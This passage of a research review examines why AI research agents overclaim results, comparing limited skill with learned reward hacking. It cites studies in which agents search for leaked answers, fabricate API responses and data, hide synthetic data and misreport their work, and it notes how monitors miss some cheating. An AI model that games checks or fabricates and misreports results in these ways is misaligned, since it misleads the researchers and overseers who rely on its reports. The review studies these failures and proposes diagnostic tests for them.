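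Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, but the agents differed in how they presented it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as successful in 43.2% and questioned its validity in 34.7%. Claude's notes would give a writing agent a much better chance of producing an accurate paper.

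### Searching for answers in late 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which gave eight models 20 hard problems from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per problem. Gui removed the later versions of the code, which contained the solutions, and blocked internet access. The agents could read files but not change them, so the study measured attempts to find an existing answer.

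Nearly every model made such attempts. The models usually began with honest work and, when that stalled, searched the project's history for the official fix. Some went on to examine deleted versions or search the whole file system. The attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the benchmark's creators might have left the solution behind.

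Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found suspicious commands in only one task. That task was about a faulty build system, and inspecting installed packages is a normal part of such a task. Gui did not test any GPT models.

Gui believes that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that accidentally contained them. The reasoning about leftover solutions fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary training, and a model could also have read about such leaks. Some of the searches are also ambiguous, because programmers often have legitimate reasons to look through a project's history and installed libraries.

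### What carries over to papers

A coding exploit can inflate a paper most directly by corrupting the experiment. If an agent tampers with a metric or, like R1-Zero, invents its scores, even an honest writing agent may copy the false scores into the paper.

The habit's effect on the writing itself is less certain. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, after reasoning training, exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in their coding settings but only 43% in the others, which included customer service and sales. They suggest this may be because much of the training used coding tasks. A habit learned from failing tests may therefore weaken in settings without tests.

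One of their "coding" settings is closer to writing than to coding. The agent had to complete several short tasks, such as summarizing an article, but one task file was empty. A script checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read this script and then invented a summary of the missing article. When the instructions allowed agents to skip tasks they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still had a rate of 7%. Most of the models could evidently recognize that the file was empty and skip the task.

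No script passes or fails a paper's text, but readers, like a test script, usually see only part of the work. They can see whether a table is complete, but usually not whether the runs behind it took place. An agent that has learned to satisfy the visible part of a check could treat a conference template the same way. If it has instead learned to find and get around specific tests, it has nothing to exploit in the template.

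Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no reward hacking in Gui's tests, yet most of its papers in *Into the Unknown* contained false claims of completed work. Training against coding exploits may not have carried over to its writing, or the false claims may come from poor record-keeping rather than reward hacking. The coding results can't show which explanation is right, because a false sentence, unlike a pass on an impossible test, could be an honest mistake.

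Prose is also harder to protect than a grader. A scaffold can copy scores into a table from files the agent can't edit, much as Thaman protected the grading. But a sentence such as "we verified all results" doesn't correspond to a single saved value, and even good monitors can accept a plausible explanation. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4 caught at most 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. In one case it missed, the agent wrote code that contradicted the task and said the change kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up this explanation or misunderstood the task.

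## Tests that separate the causes in research agents

Researchers can learn more about why an agent overclaims by changing its circumstances, or by looking at features of its errors that the two explanations predict differently. In their simplest form, the predictions for five such tests are:

| Test | If limited capability is the cause | If learned gaming is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Make honest completion impossible | The agent overlooks the obstacle, or reports it if it is obvious | The agent notices the obstacle and delivers a complete report anyway |
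| Compare more and less capable agents | Inflated claims become rare as skill rises | Inflated claims persist until the rewards change |
| Count errors by direction | Errors help and hurt the agent's own method equally often | Most errors help it |
| Ask the agent separately what it did | It repeats the false account | It gives a correct account |
| Require a record for every claim | False claims fall because the record corrects the agent | False claims fall where the check reaches and continue elsewhere |

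Nobody appears to have run all five tests on the same agents, so the evidence for each comes from different models and tasks.

### Tasks with no honest way to finish

A fair test needs a failure the agent can't fix, like the crashed baseline. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research tasks built around such obstacles. In one, the agent has to analyze sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contains only column headings. In another, it has to use a particular commercial language model to analyze interviews, but it has no key to access that model. The agent can end a run by submitting a report or by quitting with an explanation.

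The researchers ran seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, once on each task. They labeled the runs by hand and found clear misconduct in 36 of 231 (15.6%). Another 43 runs were unsound or incomplete but did not amount to misconduct.

Although Yang and colleagues describe admitting failure as the only correct response in every task, an agent could complete some of them honestly. The clear failures were concentrated where something essential was missing:

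| Type of task | Clear failures |
|---|---|
| A required tool, procedural step or dataset is missing | 19 of 63 runs (30%) |
| The data are ambiguous, anomalous or inconsistent | 15 of 84 runs (18%) |
| The agent can succeed by following ordinary rules, such as reporting every metric | 2 of 84 runs (2%) |

This pattern fits the optimization explanation, since an agent gains most from misreporting when honest work can't succeed. But the last group may be easier because its rules, such as not tuning a model on test data, are among the best known in machine learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned them well.

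Some of the failures are hard to explain as oversights. When Qwen3.5 had no API key for the required model, it wrote a fake response from that model, with a message identifier and usage figures, and reported its analysis as if the call had succeeded. It is very unlikely that Qwen3.5 mistook the response for a real one, because it had just written it.

In another case, a model identified a flaw but did not correct it. The task supplied 7,200 monthly records from a retailer that sets each store's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. Because sales determine advertising, a simple regression will exaggerate the effect of advertising on sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a code comment about whether it could use the budget rule to construct an instrumental variable, a standard tool for separating cause from effect. It then dropped the idea, ran a more ordinary regression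 and reported a return of about 1,099% on advertising.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to pressure to deliver rather than a lack of ability. The comment shows that Gemini had noticed the problem, but not that it could solve it. Gemini may even have been right to drop the idea, because last month's sales also help predict this month's sales directly. But it could have warned readers, without any further skill, that the 1,099% might not be a causal effect.

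A third case is more ambiguous. Kimi 2.5 Pro noticed a sudden jump in a series of flame-speed measurements and treated it as a second type of combustion. It offered four physical explanations but didn't consider measurement error. This could be poor scientific judgment, like that of the agents that misread the light-sensor data.

### What changed when the pressure was removed

The original instructions forbade agents from stopping because of missing data. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues removed this rule and similar passages and repeated the three missing-data tasks. Each of the seven models attempted each task three times under both sets of instructions.

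| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent generated synthetic data and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

All six models that had hidden synthetic data did so less often without the pressure. The seventh, GPT-5.2, generated no synthetic data in any of these runs, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that all seven models did. The 3.2% excludes three runs in which GLM only partially disclosed its synthetic data. Including them would raise the figure to 7.9%.

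The models could therefore usually disclose what they had done, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they hid it more often under pressure. However, this pressure came from the instructions, not from rewards in training. An equally skilled model trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning might have responded to them the same way.

Because the rate of synthetic data was almost unchanged, Yang and colleagues also argue that models have an internal preference for completing tasks, and that the main cause is a lack of training in honest refusal. The experiment supports this only weakly, because much of the pressure to finish probably remained. The shortened instructions still included a request for a publication-quality report with figures. The description of the quitting tool called its use a "project failure", and the researchers don't list this phrase among the passages they removed.

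The total was stable, but results on some tasks also changed. With the pressure removed, Gemini generated data for the empty machine file in one run instead of three, and for an electricity forecast in two runs instead of none.

Even if the preference is real, its origin is unclear. A base model would also tend to fill an empty table, and post-training might have strengthened this tendency by rewarding complete answers, or failed to remove it. These explanations all predict synthetic data, and Yang and colleagues did not test a base model or earlier checkpoint that could distinguish between them. The empty-file task is short enough for small open models to attempt, so researchers could run it on checkpoints saved before and after reinforcement learning.

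Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of honesty. Agents often mentioned the synthetic data in a limitations section but left their findings and recommendations unchanged. A maintenance schedule based on invented sensor readings is unsupported even if the paper later discloses that the readings were invented.

### Whether overclaiming falls with capability

Newer agents often pass integrity checks more easily, as GPT-6 Astra did in *Into the Unknown*. But developers tend to improve skill and honesty training at the same time, so comparing successive models can't show how much of the improvement came from skill.

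Comparing models from different developers has the same problem. On *SciIntegrity-Bench*, the number of clear failures in 33 tasks ranged from one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues see partial support for the idea that more capable models commit less misconduct, but the relationship is uneven. DeepSeek V3.2 had three failures, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had five. With one run per task, a difference this small could easily be chance.

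*The MASK Benchmark* covers a wider range of capability, although its models date from early 2025 or before. It puts models in situations that encourage a false statement, then compares their statements with their answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orderings match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

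The second correlation exaggerates the effect of scale. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a belief that the model holds consistently, and small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of examples, but its accuracy was just 23.0%. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers excluded examples in which a model had no belief, and it disappeared under a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. The results therefore suggest that scale did not make models honest, but they are weaker evidence that it made them dishonest.

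Models of similar accuracy also lied at very different rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 48.4%, although their accuracy was 82.2% and 79.4%. Something other than factual knowledge must explain this gap, and training is the obvious candidate. But reinforcement learning doesn't always have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9% vs. 53.5%), while R1-Zero, which is closely related to R1, had exploited coding tasks far more often than V3.

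A cleaner test would change an agent's skill without changing its weights. Giving the same model more time to reason partly does this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Claude Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning in the pilot runs and with a very high reasoning setting in the main runs, where its literature reviews and writing were considerably better. The paper does not compare how often the model misreported results in the two conditions, and each condition had only two runs. More reasoning can also change honesty directly. In the experiments on invented tools, switching on a model's reasoning mode made it invent tools more often.

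### Which way the errors lean

If an agent mixes up numbers at random, some mistakes should make its own method look better and others should make it look worse. Suppose auditors find 40 independent errors and 30 of them favor the agent's method. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 30 favorable errors would be:

P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, summed from k = 30 to k = 40

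- X is the number of favorable errors.
- C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 errors are favorable.
- 2⁴⁰ is the number of equally likely patterns of favorable and unfavorable errors.

The result is about 0.001. Doubling it to count an equally strong imbalance in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance would be a poor explanation.

The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, and errors in papers often aren't. One faulty script can affect every number in a table. If the 40 errors came from eight mistakes that each affected five numbers, and six of those mistakes were favorable, the p-value would be about 0.29. Auditors therefore need to count the underlying mistakes rather than the affected numbers.

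Random mix-ups also don't have to help and hurt the new method equally often. If the new method is better than everything else in the agent's files, replacing its score with another method's will usually make it look worse. Other kinds of mix-up tend to make it look better. In one case that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced, the paper gave a standard deviation as the new method's error. Since a standard deviation is often smaller than the average error, this mistake can make a method look more accurate than it is. A fair test would compare the observed mistakes with those produced by picking entries at random from the same files.

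Errors can also lean in a method's favor because agents check unwelcome results more carefully. Suppose an agent makes 60 random errors, 30 that favor its method and 30 that count against it. The agent investigates when its method does surprisingly badly, so it finds and corrects 20 of the unfavorable errors. It has no reason to look for the favorable ones. Of the 40 errors that remain, 30 are favorable, as in the example above, although none was deliberate.

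A model could have learned such one-sided checking from reward, but it could also have picked it up from people, who do it too. Similarly, a tendency to make errors that favor the new method could come from reward or from published papers, which mostly report that the new method did better. Finding that errors mostly favor the new method would therefore be evidence against purely random slips, but it wouldn't show that reinforcement learning caused the pattern.

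Comparing fields could help separate imitation from reward. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related study of medicine. For each of several subfields, researchers would compare the share of published results that are positive with the true success rate in trial registries, then test whether language models make larger prediction errors where published results are more biased. The proposal has not yet produced results. Researchers could make the same comparison for research agents. If agents overclaimed most in the fields with the most biased literature, imitation would be the more likely cause.

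No published audit appears to have counted agents' errors by direction. The 53 unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues identified would be a good place to start, since the annotators have already looked for the source of each one. Whoever judges direction should ideally not know which method is the agent's own, because such labels involve judgment. When one annotator relabeled 20 of the numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

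### Asking the model separately

A model that misstates a fact may not know the correct answer. *The MASK Benchmark* can distinguish ignorance from lying because it also checks the model's answer to a neutral prompt against the truth. If a false statement matches that answer, it counts against the model's accuracy, not its honesty.

For a typical item, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, the researchers ask the neutral question three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two related questions to check that the model's belief is consistent. One group of items tests whether models invent or manipulate statistics, which is close to fabricating a result in a paper. Overall, ten leading models lied between 26.6% and 63.0% of the time.

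The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a message designed to free it from its earlier role. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, so it could often recognize its own false statements. The prompts had, however, been written to push it towards making them.

Auditors could adapt this method to the crashed-baseline example by making two copies of the agent, with identical contexts, just before it writes the results section. They would have one copy write the paper and ask the other whether the baseline run finished. If the second copy correctly answers that the run crashed, the first had the same information when it wrote the false score.

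The second copy would have to answer without opening any files, because otherwise a correct answer would show only that the agent could have looked up the crash. Even then, asking about the crash points the second copy to a line in the log that the writing copy may have overlooked. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence against ignorance than against carelessness.

A false private account is even harder to interpret. The agent may believe the account, or it may be maintaining a deception, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when Apollo Research asked it follow-up questions.

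Questions asked after the paper is finished are less useful, as a case in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows. In September 2026, while helping a researcher with a paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three unsupported claims with equal confidence. It misdescribed what one script did, said that the study lacked an instrument for a certain type of question, and based an analysis of likely criticism on a structure it had not checked.

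The researcher noticed inconsistencies and challenged the model, which then admitted that it had made up all three claims. This is weak evidence that the model knew the claims were false when it wrote them. The admission came only after the model had checked the source documents, so it may have discovered its errors then. Models also tend to agree with users who criticize them. The researcher could have tested for this by challenging some of the accurate numbers too. If the model had also admitted to inventing those, its admissions would be unreliable.

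In work published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its main answer, a separate account of where it had failed to follow its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

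A confession of this kind can also reveal omissions, such as an undisclosed substitution, which *The MASK Benchmark* doesn't count as lies. But a model writes its confession with its earlier work in view, so it may be finding faults by rereading. In that case, the confession shows that the model can detect the problem, not that it was aware of it while writing the answer. Training on confessions may also make the model better at detecting such problems without revealing why it misreported its work.

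### Requiring a record for every claim

Another approach is to stop an agent from reporting success unless a record supports it. Some of the earliest systems for automated science worked this way. Ding and colleagues describe the "Robot Scientist" program, which studied yeast genetics two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Modern agents can write claims without linking them to a record, so a scaffold has to add that link.

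*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) tested such a scaffold on eight small machine-learning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before any code runs, a first check requires the agent to list the files, measurements and run identifier that would prove success. Afterwards, a second check queries MLflow, an experiment logger, to confirm that the run exists, has finished and produced the promised files.

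Without these checks, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, and none of the claims had a supporting record. With only the second check, two tasks lacked the required evidence. With both checks, seven tasks passed, and the first check blocked the eighth because its list contained placeholder values.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the study doesn't show how many of the eight claims were false. Chen counts a claim as a hallucination if no logged run supports it, but logging was optional in the version without checks. An agent that did the work without logging it would get the same score as one that did nothing.

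The two failures in the intermediate version look more like poor record-keeping than deception. In one, the program ran but the agent did not save its output to the log. In the other, the agent promised eight measurements but recorded five. The second check rejected both, so neither unsupported claim would have reached a report, but the paper still counts them as hallucinations.

Each version attempted each task only once, but whether an agent creates a record can vary from run to run. This weakens Chen's argument that one attempt is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. In the *SciIntegrity-Bench* task with the empty machine file, the same model under the same instructions often disclosed its synthetic data in one run and hid it in another.

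The checks also test only that evidence exists, not its quality. One task required only a folder of synthetic fallback data containing the expected files. An agent could therefore pass and still write a paper that presented the synthetic data as real.

Even if the check removed every false claim from the final report, it would not identify their cause. It would work on an agent that had lost track of its runs, because it would lead the agent to look at them again. It would also work on an agent that had learned in training to claim success whenever a claim was enough, because a claim alone would no longer be enough.

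Auditors could learn more from how the agent responds to the check. Suppose they announce that they will check the main results table but not the appendix. An agent that can't keep track of its numbers should keep making errors in both places, with fewer in the table once the check corrects them. An agent that has learned to satisfy checks should make its table accurate before the check runs and leave false claims in the appendix. Some difference in accuracy between the table and the appendix would be ambiguous, since an honest agent with limited time would also concentrate on the table. Auditors could reduce this ambiguity by giving the agent ample time and asking only about facts that take one command to verify.

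An agent's response to a rejection is also informative. If it opens the log and withdraws its claim, the problem was probably poor record-keeping. If it creates an empty run with the right identifier, it is treating passing the check as the goal. Chen's scaffold allowed up to two repairs at each stage, and recording what the agents did during them would let this safeguard also serve as a diagnostic test.

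### Weak research, honestly reported

Capable agents can also fail at research without hiding the failure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, reports two case studies called shadow evaluations. In each, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote that paper review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in API credits for each project. The reviewers gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

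The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more compelling conclusion. In a project on the personalities of language models, the agent had planned to announce a positive result but dropped it after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a competing method under an equal training budget and accepted the result, which overturned the paper's main claim.

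The other project was about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent's early ideas failed, and it began writing a paper with a negative result. A test on a second model then seemed to reverse that result, which would have made the paper more marketable. The agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept the negative finding. We would expect the opposite from an agent with a general habit of favoring impressive results. But the new result contradicted a paper the agent had already drafted, which may be why it checked.

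These papers show that weak research doesn't automatically lead to concealment. One reviewer called the tabular-data paper's honesty commendable and its documentation of limitations thorough, but also identified a serious overclaim. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could, which went far beyond the data. Since the agent exaggerated a failure, poor judgment is a more natural explanation than a wish to make the method look good. However, a sweeping negative result is also easier to present as a contribution than a list of failed attempts.

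The setup may have encouraged modest claims. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and often criticized claims that went beyond the evidence, and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. The agent also knew that the researchers were evaluating it. It had to submit a paper, but the paper could report a negative result, so the agent had an honest way to finish that the empty-file task largely lacked.

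Opus 4.8 reported its work less accurately in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. The two studies used different scaffolds and auditors, so the difference can't be attributed to any one feature. But it suggests that an agent's overclaiming depends heavily on its task and instructions, not only on what its model learned in training.

The coordinating agent in the shadow evaluations caught five false reports by subordinate agents. This shows that the errors were detectable, but not whether the subordinate agents were confused or had learned to report success. Unlike the subordinate agents, the coordinating agent could reject these results without admitting a failure of its own.

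Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's scaffold. The agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. In InnovationEval, the same model didn't report the reruns that had inflated its score. Its goal there was to beat a baseline, while its goal in the tabular-data project was to answer a question, and a negative finding could count as an answer.
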